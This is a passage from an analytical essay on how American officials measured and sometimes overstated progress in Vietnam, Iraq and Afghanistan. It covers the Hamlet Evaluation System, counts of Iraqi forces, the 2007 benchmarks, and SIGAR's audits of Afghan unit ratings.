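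Pool and colleagues looked for the same tendency in advisers' monthly changes to the ratings and reported no evidence of an upward bias over a tour. Yet in their averages for 16 provinces, rises outnumber falls by about five to one. They considered most of the rises too small to suggest a drive to show progress, but admitted that advisers might be failing to report deterioration. South Vietnam may really have become safer in those months, and a revision of the form in May 1967 also caused many rating changes. The students would have had to repeat their interviews in the same hamlets later to distinguish between these explanations.

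If advisers became more generous during their tours and their successors kept the existing grades, the national figure would rise without any improvement in the hamlets. Half the advisers in the sample changed none of their predecessor's ratings in the first month. This weakens one of the main arguments in the system's favour. Pool and colleagues reasoned that a constant difference between advisers and analysts would leave the trend intact, but under these conditions the difference would grow.

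Pool and colleagues found little pressure from above, but both they and critics worried about it. Some staff at corps headquarters, the level above the provinces, told the researchers they did not trust the ratings. Pool and colleagues warned that MACV had given provinces no clear rules for assessing advisers, and that superiors might judge advisers by the ratings as these became more prominent. They wanted headquarters to demand accuracy without seeming to demand progress. Their interviews took place when the ratings were new and mattered little to an adviser's career, so they cannot show how advisers behaved once their superiors cared more about the ratings.

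Komer checked the ratings through his Pacification Studies Group, which sent Vietnamese teams to selected districts to answer the rating questions again or to survey local opinion. Many of the group's American officers had been outstanding advisers. The group belonged to the organisation that ran pacification, but it reported directly to Komer, who wanted to know where the ratings were wrong. After he left in mid-1968, its work became more routine, according to Cooper and colleagues.

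### Hiding the scoring

In January 1970 MACV replaced the original form with HES-70. Instead of awarding grades, advisers now answered multiple-choice questions about particular facts, such as whether an enemy ground attack had failed or had overrun a friendly position. Staff in Saigon then calculated the grade by a method the advisers were not supposed to know. A glossary added in 1971 defined even adverbs such as "regularly" (more than half the time) and "sporadically" (one to three times a month).

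NARA's *List of Scanned Documentation* (2023), a guide to the data files in the US National Archives, describes how the rating was calculated. Nineteen partial scores on subjects such as enemy military presence, education and land ownership fed into six broader scores, then into three for security, politics, and social and economic conditions, and finally into one overall grade. Users could now look at security separately.

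The redesign, HES-70, was meant to fix several faults. More than 250 advisers had each been applying their own idea of what a B rating meant, which made districts hard to compare. Some of the old descriptions combined several conditions, so a hamlet could meet some but not others. The old system also ignored large, thinly populated areas because it rated only hamlets, so HES-70 added questions about whole villages.

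Under the old system, an adviser who thought a hamlet deserved a B could choose grades that averaged to a B, whether out of ambition or confidence in his own opinion. HES-70 concealed the weights, so he could not easily work back from the grade he wanted to the answers that would produce it. Cooper and colleagues thought that this worked and that the objective questions frustrated anyone hoping to win "brownie points" from a superior. They mention such attempts as a possibility and give no example.

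Because of this secrecy, an adviser who saw a hamlet's grade fall could not tell which facts had caused it or know what to fix. The system also made less use of experienced officers who knew more about their districts than any questionnaire could record. Cooper and colleagues recommended combining objective questions with written assessments by qualified observers and separate intelligence on the enemy.

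Hiding the weights could not prevent every kind of bias. Any officer could guess that reporting an overrun outpost would lower the grade, so one determined to look successful could still leave it out. An adviser who relied on an optimistic district chief would still enter the chief's version of the facts in good faith.

A new scale can also prevent comparison with earlier years, as later happened with the top grade for Afghan units. MACV handled this better in 1970 by running the old and new systems side by side for the six months before the change. It adopted another scoring model in 1971. The ratings from 1967 to the end of the series in January 1974 therefore come from several different scales. NARA also notes that the later files repeat quarterly answers in the months between, so some of the month-to-month stability comes from copying.

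### What later researchers did with the ratings

The files are a rare monthly record of thousands of hamlets during a civil war. In *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (2009), the political scientists Stathis Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher used the ratings to measure which side controlled each hamlet. They found that the Viet Cong mainly killed selected individuals where they had predominant but incomplete control, while American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mainly where the Viet Cong were strongest. Both kinds of violence were less common in the most contested hamlets. They had theoretical reasons to expect this pattern, which would be unlikely to appear if the ratings were mostly noise.

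In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (2018), the economists Melissa Dell and Pablo Querubin used the hidden scores to study the effects of bombing. The computer calculated a score with decimals and rounded it to a whole grade, which planners used in deciding where to bomb. Two hamlets with almost identical scores could therefore receive different grades and different amounts of bombing. By comparing such hamlets, Dell and Querubin found that bombing increased the Viet Cong's military and political activity and weakened local government. Their method requires that nobody could deliberately push a hamlet across a rounding threshold, which would have been hard for advisers who did not know the formula.

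Both studies rely on the ratings to show how hamlets differed from one another. If every adviser had rated hamlets half a grade too high, the hamlets would still have ranked in the same order, and Dell and Querubin would still have been comparing near-identical places. But the percentage given to the public would have been wrong, because many hamlets would have moved from D to C.

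## Iraqi forces and political benchmarks, 2003–2014

American officials had used the hamlet ratings to argue that the war in Vietnam was going well. In Iraq, the United States went further by making its own withdrawal depend on the progress of local forces. The US-led coalition that overthrew Saddam Hussein in April 2003 dissolved his army the following month and began building new forces. That October it adopted a plan to hand over security to them, first locally, then regionally and finally nationwide, so that foreign troops could gradually leave. President George W. Bush later summarized the policy: "As the Iraqis stand up, we will stand down."

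Officials therefore had a reason to overrate Iraqi forces, because a favourable report brought a popular withdrawal closer. But they also had a reason not to, since American troops would have to stay or return if the Iraqis failed. A commander who expected to lose his American battalions once his Iraqi partners were ready had a reason to call those partners unready.

The coalition's optimism about Iraqi forces soon proved wrong. Christoff (2005), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, described the events in *Rebuilding Iraq*, testimony to a House subcommittee. In February 2004, the coalition cited the growing capability of Iraqi forces and tried to hand over to them quickly. By March those forces numbered about 203,000. In April insurgents increased their attacks, and many Iraqi units collapsed. Some fought alongside the coalition,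 but others abandoned their posts or even helped the insurgents. GAO reported that the United States, which had planned to cut its force to 105,000 by May, decided to keep about 138,000 troops in Iraq until at least the end of 2005.

The total of 203,000 included 78,000 guards whose job was to protect public buildings from theft and vandalism. The State and Defense departments stopped counting these guards in September 2004, which made the total smaller but a better guide to how many Iraqis might fight insurgents.

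### "Trained and equipped"

At the end of February 2005, the State Department reported 141,761 Iraqi personnel, 52% of the 271,041 that the coalition wanted by July 2006. It listed 59,695 "operational" troops under the Defence Ministry and 82,072 "trained and equipped" police and other forces under the Interior Ministry, although these two figures add up to 141,767.

Christoff told the subcommittee that this total overstated the number of people serving. The Defence Ministry left out soldiers who were absent without leave, but the Interior Ministry included absent police. US Defense Department officials thought the absentees probably numbered in the tens of thousands. If 20,000 Interior Ministry personnel were absent, for example, the total would fall to about 122,000, or 45% of the target. Nobody could calculate the real figure, because police stations did not report consistently. A senior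 official at the US embassy in Baghdad said the coalition did not know how many police were on duty at any time.

The error started in Iraqi police stations, and American officials did not hide it from the auditors. The State and Defense departments generally agreed with Christoff's testimony, but they kept adding together two figures that treated absentees differently. Anyone who saw only the total would have thought Iraq had more police than it did.

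It had also become harder to tell what "equipped" meant. In September 2004, the State Department was still publishing how many weapons, vehicles, radios and sets of body armour each force needed and how many it had received. By March 2005, neither department was releasing this information. They may have withheld it to keep it from the insurgents, but this also meant that Congress could no longer see it in the public reports.

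Even men who were present and properly equipped might have been trained for a different job. New police took an eight-week course, which their American trainers in Jordan said prepared them for community policing in a peaceful environment. By the end of 2004, more than 1,500 Iraqi police had died in the violence. Members of the National Guard, who were supposed to support internal security, had three weeks of basic training before any further instruction. The coalition did not yet have a system for rating whether units could carry out their missions, and the one it was planning would probably have Iraqi brigade commanders assess their own units.

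American commanders did not claim that the total proved Iraqi forces were ready. On 1 March 2005, General John Abizaid, head of US Central Command, told a Senate committee that these forces could not yet take on the insurgency without coalition help.

By September the Americans were rating Iraqi battalions. General George Casey, the US commander in Iraq, told the same committee that only one could fight without American help, according to CBS News' *Iraqi Military Not Ready For Solo*. The Pentagon had put the number at three in June. A battalion had about 700 soldiers, Sun Journal (2005) reported, and Casey blamed the fall on personnel changes. Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, responded, "It doesn't feel like progress" (WRVO, 2005).

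Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained that people were "chasing the wrong rabbit" by fixating on one or three battalions out of 100, according to DefenceTalk. He had a point, because a battalion could fight well and still miss the top grade if it relied on Americans for supplies. Casey told the senators that Iraqi forces would not be independent for some time, as they lacked "an institutional base to support them", Dawn reported. But the plan was for the Americans to leave, so the top grade was a reasonable test of whether it could succeed, even if it was a harsh measure of how much the battalions had improved.

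Casey's testimony also suggests that commanders did not always exaggerate. Fox News noted that the administration was calling the training of Iraqi forces the key to bringing American troops home, yet Casey reported a decline to the legislators funding it. He also softened his earlier forecast that a "fairly substantial" withdrawal could begin the following spring.

### One day in July 2006

The strength Iraqi forces needed depended on how much violence they would face, and the US military was leaving much of it out of its count. The Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel led by James Baker and Lee Hamilton, noted that the military had reported 93 attacks or significant acts of violence for one day in July 2006. A careful review of that day's reports found 1,100, so the official figure included about 8% of them.

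CBS News' *Iraq Study Group Says Military Understates Violence* (2006) lists the counting rules that led the U.S. military to understate violence in Iraq. The murder of an Iraqi did not necessarily count as an attack. The database also excluded sectarian attacks whose perpetrators nobody could identify, and roadside bomb, rocket and mortar attacks that hurt no American personnel.

These rules might suit a commander whose main concern is protecting his own troops. They would also distort the trend little if the mix of violence stayed the same, but by 2006 Iraqis were increasingly killing one another. If attacks on Americans fell from 90 to 80 a day while unattributed killings of Iraqis rose from 200 to 1,000, a database that left out the killings would show an 11% improvement, although total violence had more than tripled.

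The group examined only one day, and it counted 1,100 acts of violence using a broader definition than the military used to count 93. Its finding therefore does not show that the military missed more than 90% of the violence every day. The group complained that good policy is difficult to make when officials collect information in a way that minimises its conflict with their goals. This complaint describes the effect of the rules but does not establish a motive for them.

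### Eighteen benchmarks

In January 2007, Bush announced a "surge" of additional troops to reduce the violence and give Iraqi politicians time to settle their differences. That May, Congress passed a law that made American strategy conditional on the Iraqi government meeting 18 benchmarks. Eight concerned legislation and political rights, nine security, and one reconstruction spending. Most came from commitments that Iraqi leaders had made the year before.

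The law also changed how the administration benefited from good news. In 2005, progress by Iraqi forces had been an argument for bringing American troops home. In 2007, the administration wanted to continue the surge, and optimistic reports helped its case because Congress might try to end the surge if Iraq showed no progress.

Congress required the president to assess whether Iraq was making "satisfactory progress" towards each benchmark, and GAO to assess whether Iraq had met it, so progress on an unmet benchmark could still be rated satisfactory. The White House's *Initial Iraq Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007), published in July, defined satisfactory progress as a positive trend since January that was heading towards success in the near term. GAO's *Securing, Stabilizing, and Rebuilding Iraq* (2007), published in September, added a "partially met" grade for 14 of the benchmarks.

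The White House rated eight benchmarks satisfactory, eight unsatisfactory and two mixed, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New White House report shows progress on only one benchmark*. GAO found that Iraq had met three, partially met four and not met eleven. This table compares the two ratings for each benchmark.

| White House rating, July 2007 | GAO: met | GAO: partially met | GAO: not met |
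|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory (8) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Mixed (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Unsatisfactory (8) | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The two assessments agree closely about which benchmarks were going better. The White House had called satisfactory every benchmark that GAO judged at least partially met. Most of the difference between the White House's eight successes and GAO's three therefore comes from their different tests, and exaggeration does not explain the whole gap.

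The exception was the review of Iraq's constitution. A committee of the Iraqi parliament had been working on it since November 2006 and had obtained more time. It still had to settle the president's powers, the status of the disputed city of Kirkuk, and the division of power between Baghdad and the regions. The White House acknowledged this but rated progress satisfactory because the committee existed and had made headway on other matters. The "positive trend" standard left a lot of room for such a judgement while the hardest questions were still unresolved.

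The White House also chose a generous measure for the benchmark on spending $10 billion on reconstruction. According to GAO, it rated this benchmark satisfactory because Iraq's finance ministry was releasing money to other ministries and to the provinces. GAO instead measured spending by the central ministries, which had spent $1.5 billion of $6.25 billion, or 24%, with more than half the year gone. Although this was already more than the $1.4 billion they had spent in all of 2006, Iraq was still likely to miss the target.

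A stricter test could not make up for a poorly chosen benchmark. Congress asked Iraq only to set up committees to support the security plan for Baghdad. The White House rated this satisfactory and GAO rated it met, although the White House admitted that the committees' contribution so far "has not been adequate".

The White House gave an unsatisfactory rating for the number of Iraqi units that could operate independently and reported that the number had fallen slightly since January. It blamed combat losses, a shortage of officers, and a 20% increase in the personnel and equipment that each unit was supposed to have. The increase made Iraqi forces look worse by making the top grade harder to reach, but the administration reported the result anyway. GAO also found a decline from March to July.

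#### How independent was GAO?

GAO let the departments it was checking comment on a draft of its report. According to Luban (2007), in *Iraq*, someone leaked the draft to the *Washington Post* before GAO published the final version, fearing that the Pentagon and other agencies would water the report down. GAO did raise two ratings from "not met" to "partially met" after the Pentagon objected.

One benchmark concerned three Iraqi brigades sent to Baghdad. Some of their units were short of soldiers, equipment and vehicles, but the American commander embedded with them vouched for their ability to fight. He was well placed to know, but he was also judging units he had been sent to help. The other benchmark concerned safe havens for armed groups. The Pentagon pointed to more than eighty operations in Sadr City, a Baghdad district where a Shia militia was strong. That count is an output measure,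 and GAO noted that hostile forces could still organise and attack from the district.

GAO refused to change its rating on sectarian violence, though the White House cited military data showing a decrease since February. GAO replied that counting sectarian killings requires knowing the killer's motive, and that average daily attacks on civilians had stayed about the same for six months. Total attacks had fallen in July mainly because insurgents attacked coalition forces less often. As with the July 2006 figures, the trend depended on which victims the military counted.

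GAO published these disputes and explained its changes, so Congress could judge whether the Pentagon's objections had merit. Readers of the 1963 intelligence estimate on Vietnam did not have that opportunity.

#### Progress without the laws

By mid-September the White House had raised its count of satisfactory benchmarks to nine, with seven unsatisfactory and two not rated, according to Government Executive's *Administration plays down report on Iraq benchmarks* (2007). The newly satisfactory benchmark was reform of de-Ba'athification, the policy that barred many members of Saddam's party from public jobs. Iraq's main leaders had announced a basic agreement on the reform on 26 August, but parliament had not passed a law to enact it.

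The White House's *Benchmark Assessment Report* (2007) argued that Iraq was already achieving some aims of the benchmark laws even though it had not passed them. Baghdad was sharing oil revenue with the provinces, and more than 45,000 former Ba'athists from the old armed services had received pensions or returned to state jobs. In Anbar, a largely Sunni province, tribes had turned against al-Qaida, and attacks had fallen to less than a quarter of their January rate.

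This argument relied on examples chosen by the administration rather than on a list that Congress could check. But the White House had already said in July that most of the political benchmarks were "lagging indicators" that would improve only after security did, so it had not invented the argument to excuse the September ratings. It also admitted in September that national political progress was disappointing.

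Later events partly supported the White House's optimism. Iraq's parliament passed the de-Ba'athification law the White House had expected in January 2008, and violence fell sharply that year. GAO had nonetheless been right that Iraq had not yet met the benchmark. Neither assessment could show whether the law would reconcile Sunnis to the government.

### The police in Basra

Britain, which was responsible for security in south-eastern Iraq, including Basra, also wanted to leave. In 2005 its government was planning to reduce its forces there while preparing to send troops to Helmand in Afghanistan. The reductions depended on Iraqis taking over security, but militias had infiltrated Basra's police.

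On 19 September 2005, ten days before Casey's testimony, Basra police arrested two British special forces soldiers. British troops broke into the Jameat police station while rescuing them. The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that the incident should have made the British government examine more carefully whether the conditions for reducing its forces would be met in time. On Christmas Day 2006, British troops stormed the same station, found more than a hundred prisoners, some with signs of torture, and demolished the building.

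The inquiry's volume on security sector reform criticised how Britain had measured progress. The government had no way to assess the quality of Iraqi forces, so it concentrated on how many officers had completed training, which gave it a misleading sense of comfort. This figure did not distinguish militia members from honest recruits.

The inquiry also found that after 2006, Britain's determination to withdraw led it to lower its aims to forces that would be "good enough" for Iraq. Lower aims could have been sensible, just as Sir Francis Humphrys had a reasonable case in 1931 that Iraq did not need to be perfect to govern itself. But the British government never made clear what "good enough" meant in practice, so nobody could show that the police had fallen short, and ministers could treat whatever Britain left behind as sufficient.

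The inquiry wrote with hindsight, but much of its evidence came from official papers from the time, in which soldiers, police advisers and diplomats described the infiltration. People in the reporting chain therefore knew that the police were failing. The inquiry also thought the Iraqi army had developed much better than the police, so its criticism of Basra does not apply equally to every force Britain helped to train.

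### Mosul and the ghost soldiers

American forces left Iraq in December 2011. In June 2014 fighters from the Islamic State, a jihadist group that had grown out of al-Qaida in Iraq, captured Mosul, one of the country's largest cities. Iraqi soldiers and police greatly outnumbered the attackers on paper, but many fled or had already left.

That November the new prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, told parliament that investigators had found 50,000 ghost soldiers in four army divisions. Some were real men who gave their officers part of their pay in exchange for staying home. Afghan commanders ran the same kind of fraud.

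The Iraqi officers who falsified the rosters were deceiving their own government, which paid the salaries and needed to know how many soldiers it had. American officers reported separately to Washington, and by 2014 they had not worked alongside Iraqi battalions for two and a half years. A false roster from 2014 therefore cannot show that an American rating from 2007, or even 2011, was dishonest.

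The collapse is relevant to whether American training had produced an army that could last without American help. Casey had identified the lack of supporting institutions in 2005, and GAO had shown the same year that nobody knew how many police were actually on duty. The inability to check rosters, which makes an army easy to defraud, was therefore visible early, although the 50,000 ghost soldiers may have been added to the payroll much later.

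### Intelligence at Central Command

American forces returned to Iraq in 2014 to help fight the Islamic State. In 2015, intelligence analysts at Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, complained that their superiors were changing assessments to make the campaign and the Iraqi forces look more successful. If they were right, senior officers were distorting reports within the chain of command, as Harold Ford described happening in Saigon in the early 1960s.

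The Defense Department's inspector general investigated whether senior intelligence officials at the command had falsified, distorted, delayed or suppressed intelligence. The report, released in early 2017, did not substantiate the allegation that they had done so intentionally. But it found that many analysts believed their leaders were trying to present a rosier picture, and it criticised those leaders for managing and communicating with their staff poorly.

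This finding deserves weight because investigators questioned both the analysts and the people they accused. When an editor asks for better evidence before accepting a gloomy judgement, the analyst who wrote it may see this as suppression, even if the request is justified. The inspector general works within the Defense Department, but the law protects his independence, and he published findings that embarrassed the command.

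A task force of House Republicans had reached a harsher conclusion in August 2016. It found that the assessments approved by the command's leaders were typically more positive than events justified, and consistently more positive than those of other intelligence agencies. Its members had a reason to find fault, since they opposed President Barack Obama and published during an election campaign. But both conclusions can be true, because leaders who sincerely expected success may have demanded more proof from pessimists than from optimists.

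## The rating of Afghan forces and institutions, 2002–2021

Twice during the war, the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) examined how the coalition graded individual Afghan units, whereas outside auditors in Iraq mostly checked totals and benchmarks. The United States had helped overthrow the Taliban government in late 2001 and started building a new Afghan army in 2002. From 2005 it graded Afghan units, partly to judge when foreign troops could leave. By the time the Afghan forces collapsed in August 2021, Congress had appropriated nearly $90 billion for them, according to SIGAR.

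### The first grades, 2005–2010

Under the first system, the Capability Milestone ratings, foreign officers who advised or fought alongside an Afghan unit graded it each month from 1 (the best) to 4. Coalition headquarters compiled a national summary, and the Defense Department reported the results to the president and Congress. The department said a unit at grade 1 should be capable of "independent operations". At the end of March 2010, 34 of 150 army units (23%) and 15 of 130 police units (12%) had that grade.

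SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) was the first independent evaluation of these grades. Auditors visited 18 units and read many of the assessments behind the ratings. They found that the grades depended more on a unit's supplies and personnel than on whether it could do its job. On the police form, 70% of the measures were counts of personnel, training and equipment. "If your numbers are good, the form will spit out a high CM rating," wrote an adviser in Kunduz province, who thought this made the local police look more competent than they were. Police in the top-rated district of Bati Kot had ten vehicles, which the form counted, but only three capable drivers.

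Army grades had a similar flaw. One battalion received the top grade for personnel because 795 men were assigned to its 796 authorised posts. Only 469 of those men, or 59%, were present for duty, and a grade based on that number would have been a 3. An adviser could fill in the form honestly and still overstate the battalion's strength by 70%.

High grades often did not last. In the year to January 2010, 20 of the 51 army battalions and 22 of the 31 police districts that held grade 1 dropped at least one level. Some units probably got worse because trained men left and foreign advisers moved on to weaker ones. New advisers may also have corrected grades that had always been too high. SIGAR's figures do not show how many of the drops had each cause. Either way, a top grade was a poor guide for planning a withdrawal, because it did not reliably indicate how a unit would perform a year later.

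The police of Baghlan-e Jadid, a district in northern Afghanistan, reached grade 1 in August 2008. In June 2009 they became the only district force to graduate from the training programme, and all their foreign advisers left. Nobody assessed them again, but coalition headquarters still listed them at grade 1 in March 2010. When SIGAR asked to visit in February 2010, American police advisers said the district was not secure, and an official at headquarters said it was "overrun with insurgents".

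Some mistakes made the Afghan forces look worse. The Defense Department's reports to Congress graded as many as 559 police units, although foreign advisers were assessing only 229 in March 2010. The department had given the unassessed units grade 4, the lowest. Afghan commanders also had a reason to avoid high grades, because a unit that reached grade 1 could lose its advisers and the protection, supplies and money that came with them. American commanders in Iraq had the same incentive to call their partners unready.

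The definition of grade 1 was also generous. An order from coalition headquarters in November 2009 allowed a grade 1 battalion to depend on foreign forces for air strikes, medical evacuation and artillery. A battalion could meet the definition and still be unable to fight without foreign aircraft. In May 2021 the United States withdrew the contractors who maintained the Afghan air force's planes on site. According to SIGAR, Afghan units relied on that air force for supplies and complained that they lacked the ammunition, food and water to keep fighting.

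### "Independent with advisers"

In April 2010 coalition headquarters replaced these grades with the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool. Afghan units supplied figures on their personnel, equipment and training. Foreign advisers combined these with their own judgement to rate each unit overall and in 14 areas, such as leadership and logistics.

The new ratings were harsher at first. In early 2011, according to Young, none of the army's 134 battalions could operate independently, and only 32% were "effective with advisers". A year earlier, 34 army units had the grade that the Defense Department equated with independence. The two counts may not cover the same units, but a command that wanted only good news would have had little reason to adopt a system that produced such low ratings.

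In March 2011, Representative Robert Andrews pointed out to General David Petraeus, the US commander in Afghanistan, that no army or police unit had reached the "independent" level. He asked what improvement he could expect in the next six months. In July the coalition began transferring responsibility for security to the Afghans, and in August it renamed the top level "independent with advisers". Twelve army battalions had that rating by February 2012. In April the Defense Department told Congress that the number of police units at that level had risen from 0 in August 2011 to 39 in January 2012.

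Young says the military lowered the bar to make progress look faster. SIGAR's *Afghan National Security Forces* (2014) had reached a milder conclusion after comparing the written criteria. It found that headquarters had changed the rating levels four times since April 2010, but that the standards for a unit's overall rating had "generally remained consistent". Some thresholds for particular areas did change. In July 2010, headquarters raised the share of police who had to have basic training for a third-level rating from a third to a half. In August 2011, it lowered the share of critical equipment an army unit needed to be "effective with advisers" from more than 85% to 75%. Officials told SIGAR that they changed the levels because ratings had become artificially inflated and advisers did not understand the differences between them.

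Young and the auditors can both be partly right, because an adviser who would not call a battalion "independent" might call it "independent with advisers" under the same written criteria. According to a news report quoted by the blog emptywheel, GAO found that changes in key definitions were responsible "in part" for the increase that the Defense Department reported in April 2012. The coalition would have had to rate the same units under both names to measure how much of the increase came from those changes.

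The 0 in the department's report is also a weak baseline. The new name was introduced that August, so few units, if any, could already have received it. A count starting that month could rise even if no police unit improved.

A 2008 law required the department to report how many Afghan units could operate independently and, separately, how many could operate only with foreign support. The new rating name, "independent with advisers", blurred that distinction. Speaking from memory in 2023 for SIGAR's oral history project, the director of SIGAR's lessons-learned programme said he had asked whether the name meant that the department doubted the units could be independent. Someone there replied that it just meant "they're independent, but they have advisors with them".

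Young counts seven rating systems between 2010 and 2014. SIGAR's auditors describe only three, so Young is probably counting revisions separately. The last of the three began in July 2013 and rated brigades instead of battalions. On either count, nobody could follow a battalion's progress through these years on a single scale.

### Units that nobody rated

As foreign troops left, advisers stopped assessing many Afghan units. This table uses SIGAR's counts from the 2014 audit.

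| | January–April 2012 | April–July 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Army units "independent with advisers" | 20 | 93 |
| Army units assessed | 200 | 195 |
| Army units not assessed | 4 | 121 |
| Police units "independent with advisers" | 65 | 64 |
| Police units assessed | 342 | 116 |
| Police units not assessed | 24 | 401 |

The share of assessed police units at the top level rose from 19% to 55% because advisers assessed 226 fewer units. The number of units at that level fell by one. If advisers left the weakest or most dangerous districts first, the percentage would have risen even if no unit had changed. But the coalition also wanted to move advisers away from strong units, which would have lowered the percentage. SIGAR did not report which kind of unit dropped out of the assessments more often.

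The army's figures are more encouraging. The number of units at the top level rose by 73 while the number assessed barely changed, so leaving out weak units cannot alone explain the increase. Either the army improved or advisers rated units more generously. SIGAR said the figures showed some improvement, but it had audited the rating system and had not tested any battalions itself.

Coalition officials told the auditors that their confidence in the overall assessment fell as advisers left, and that they would have to rely more on Afghan units' reports about themselves. *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014), a news report on the audit, noted that US commanders had given Afghan forces high marks for improvement.

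### Men who were missing

The Afghan government did not know how many police it had. Its records for 30 September 2010 put the force at anywhere from 111,774 to 125,218, a difference of more than a tenth, according to an audit described by the American Security Project. In 2009, foreign advisers had reported that one remote district was paying police who were absent and officers who had never worked there.

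CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"* (2021) cites a SIGAR warning that more than $300 million a year was going to personnel who did not exist. The United States did not have enough staff to check attendance. As with Iraq's ghost soldiers, local commanders committed the original fraud, but the American officials who kept citing the size of the Afghan forces as evidence of their strength had been warned about it for years.

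Real soldiers and police also left in large numbers. Young writes that the Defense Department knew a third of the Afghan forces had to be replaced every year. If everyone was equally likely to leave, 44% of one year's trainees would still be serving after two years and 30% after three. The cumulative number of men trained would still keep rising.

The Waza Zadran police district had 23 officers trained in April 2008. It earned a top rating, and as late as April 2009 officials planned to graduate it from the programme. That July, advisers found six police in the district, which was supposed to have 53. By February 2010 its rating had fallen to the lowest level.

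### Civilian projects and money spent

Civilian agencies also tended to count what they spent rather than what they achieved. According to Sopko, people and agencies seemed to answer only for whether they had spent the money, never for results.

Spending is a misleading measure of progress if too much of it damages what it is meant to build. Sopko cites a common estimate among development economists that a country can absorb foreign aid worth 15% to 45% of its annual economic output. In 2007 and 2010, American aid alone exceeded Afghanistan's entire output. Sopko argues that the excess fed corruption. If so, an agency could increase its spending, report this as progress and weaken the Afghan government at the same time. This is a more harmful version of the problem Holmström and Milgrom described, in which an agent neglects whatever the principal doesn't measure.

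The United States also spent $9 billion fighting the drug trade, but opium production rose to record levels. The United Nations published estimates of the opium crop, so anyone could see that the spending had not achieved its purpose, yet the agencies continued to treat expenditure as success.

Young offers one reason to think that civilian officials knew their optimism was unjustified. The State Department and the US Agency for International Development kept most of their money out of the Afghan government's control because they expected Afghan officials to steal or misuse it. The civilian officials clearly distrusted the ministries at the time, but they could still have been sincere in predicting improvement, since people often expect a weak institution to get stronger.

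### Why ratings rose during a tour

The director of SIGAR's lessons-learned programme said that an American officer would arrive to advise an Afghan unit and find it rated red for logistics, command and other areas. His superiors told him to make the ratings yellow by the middle of his year there and green before he left. "Human nature, they were making them green," the director said. The next officer could not understand why anyone had called the unit green, so the ratings fell again and the cycle repeated.

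Coalition officials partly confirmed this to SIGAR's auditors in 2014, saying that new teams tended to rate units lower than their predecessors had. But they thought this was because the newcomers had no access to earlier teams' observations. A drop in ratings at each handover is consistent with either explanation.

The director saw signs of both. SIGAR sent the military written questions every quarter, and he noticed that the answers were poor when a new team arrived, improved during the year and got worse again with the next team. Officers therefore seem to have learned more about Afghanistan while grading more generously. One would expect this if superiors judged them by the grades but not by their answers to SIGAR. However, the director was speaking from memory and gave no count of how often either pattern occurred.

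Attempts to make ratings consistent may have inflated them further. Some regional commanders reviewed assessments to stop advisers from lowering ratings without justification, and headquarters asked for reasons whenever a rating changed. The extra check on decreases made a rating that was too high harder to correct than one that was too low. A commander could have introduced that check only because he distrusted the judgement of newly arrived officers.

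Sopko made his strongest case against short tours in testimony to Congress in January 2020. "We have created an incentive to almost require people to lie," he said, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said each group of trainers had six to twelve months to show success, and their claims went up the chain of command until the president was describing a success that did not exist. He contrasted them with Air Force trainers, who worked with Afghan airmen for about four years, and special operations teams, who also stayed longer. Both had produced some of the best Afghan units. This is a good argument for longer tours, but Sopko did not compare how accurately the different trainers reported.

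SIGAR's *Divided Responsibility* (2019) found that no US department or military service had full responsibility for assessing progress towards American objectives. The withdrawal schedule put further pressure on those assessing progress. Government Executive (2017) quotes SIGAR's finding that officials made their plans "under politically constrained timelines" instead of basing them on realistic assessments of Afghan readiness. A later SIGAR report, quoted in Defense One's *U.S. Lacked ‘Political Will’, Resources To Build Up Afghan Forces, Report Finds* (2023), called the milestones for the Afghan forces "unrealistic".

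Young blames legislators for demanding progress too quickly. Cole Livieratos, an Army strategist who served in Afghanistan, thinks they were also too easily satisfied. For *The Subprime Strategy Crisis* (2021), he interviewed officers from US Special Operations Command and congressional staff who dealt with it. One officer said that assessments in Afghanistan helped the commander "tell his story" to his superiors and Congress but did not help inform him. A former House Armed Services Committee staffer said that only about ten percent of members asked the command difficult or relevant questions.

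Livieratos also found that officers from special operations held eight of 46 appointments to the military's top posts between September 2001 and 2020, compared with one of 44 in the previous fifteen years. The command was fighting terrorism in many countries, so its officers might have won these promotions without optimistic reports from Afghanistan. But ambitious officers could see who was being promoted. A former Special Forces officer told Livieratos that leaving impressive figures such as body counts out of a briefing put an officer's career at risk.

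### "Lying to Ourselves"

*Lying to Ourselves* (2015), by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College, argues that American officers were used to signing inaccurate reports before they went to Afghanistan. Wong and Gerras talked to officers of various ranks about the Army's many compulsory training courses, inspections and forms. An earlier study had found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. Commanders could not complete it all, but their superiors expected them to report that their soldiers had complied.

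Wong and Gerras found that officers routinely certified work that they or their soldiers had not done. Many did not think of this as lying and called it "checking the box". Wong and Gerras argued that officers had done this so often that they no longer saw an ethical choice in it.

This habit makes it hard to tell deceit from sincere optimism. An officer may know that his report is false but assume that his superiors know it too and regard the report as a formality. The report becomes misleading when it reaches a legislator who takes it at face value. Wong and Gerras did not estimate how many Army reports were false, and certifying that an unfinished course was completed is less serious than overrating a battalion, but the advisers who rated Afghan units came largely from this army.

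### Withheld figures

Ratings of individual Afghan units were already secret when SIGAR audited them in 2014, although the public could still see totals. Young reports that the Defense Department classified its assessments after the last of the seven systems. Sopko told Congress that by January 2020 it had also classified figures on Afghan troop strength, personnel losses and the condition of equipment. He exaggerated when he said that "everything that's bad news has been classified," since his office was still publishing plenty of bad news.

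In 2017 US commanders withheld figures on the Afghan forces, saying that the information belonged to the Afghan government, which had asked them not to publish it. That government had an interest in hiding its losses from the Taliban and from potential recruits. But the United States was paying for these forces, so American taxpayers also had a claim to the information. SIGAR put restricted figures in classified annexes, which members of Congress could read but not discuss in public.

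In 2019 the command stopped estimating how many districts each side controlled, saying that the estimates were of limited use to its commander. He may well have believed this, because a count of districts is little help in deciding how to fight in any of them. But the estimates were also one of the few regular public measures of whether the government was losing ground, and they had shown its position getting worse. Withholding the totals would have hidden little from the Taliban, who could tell which districts they held.

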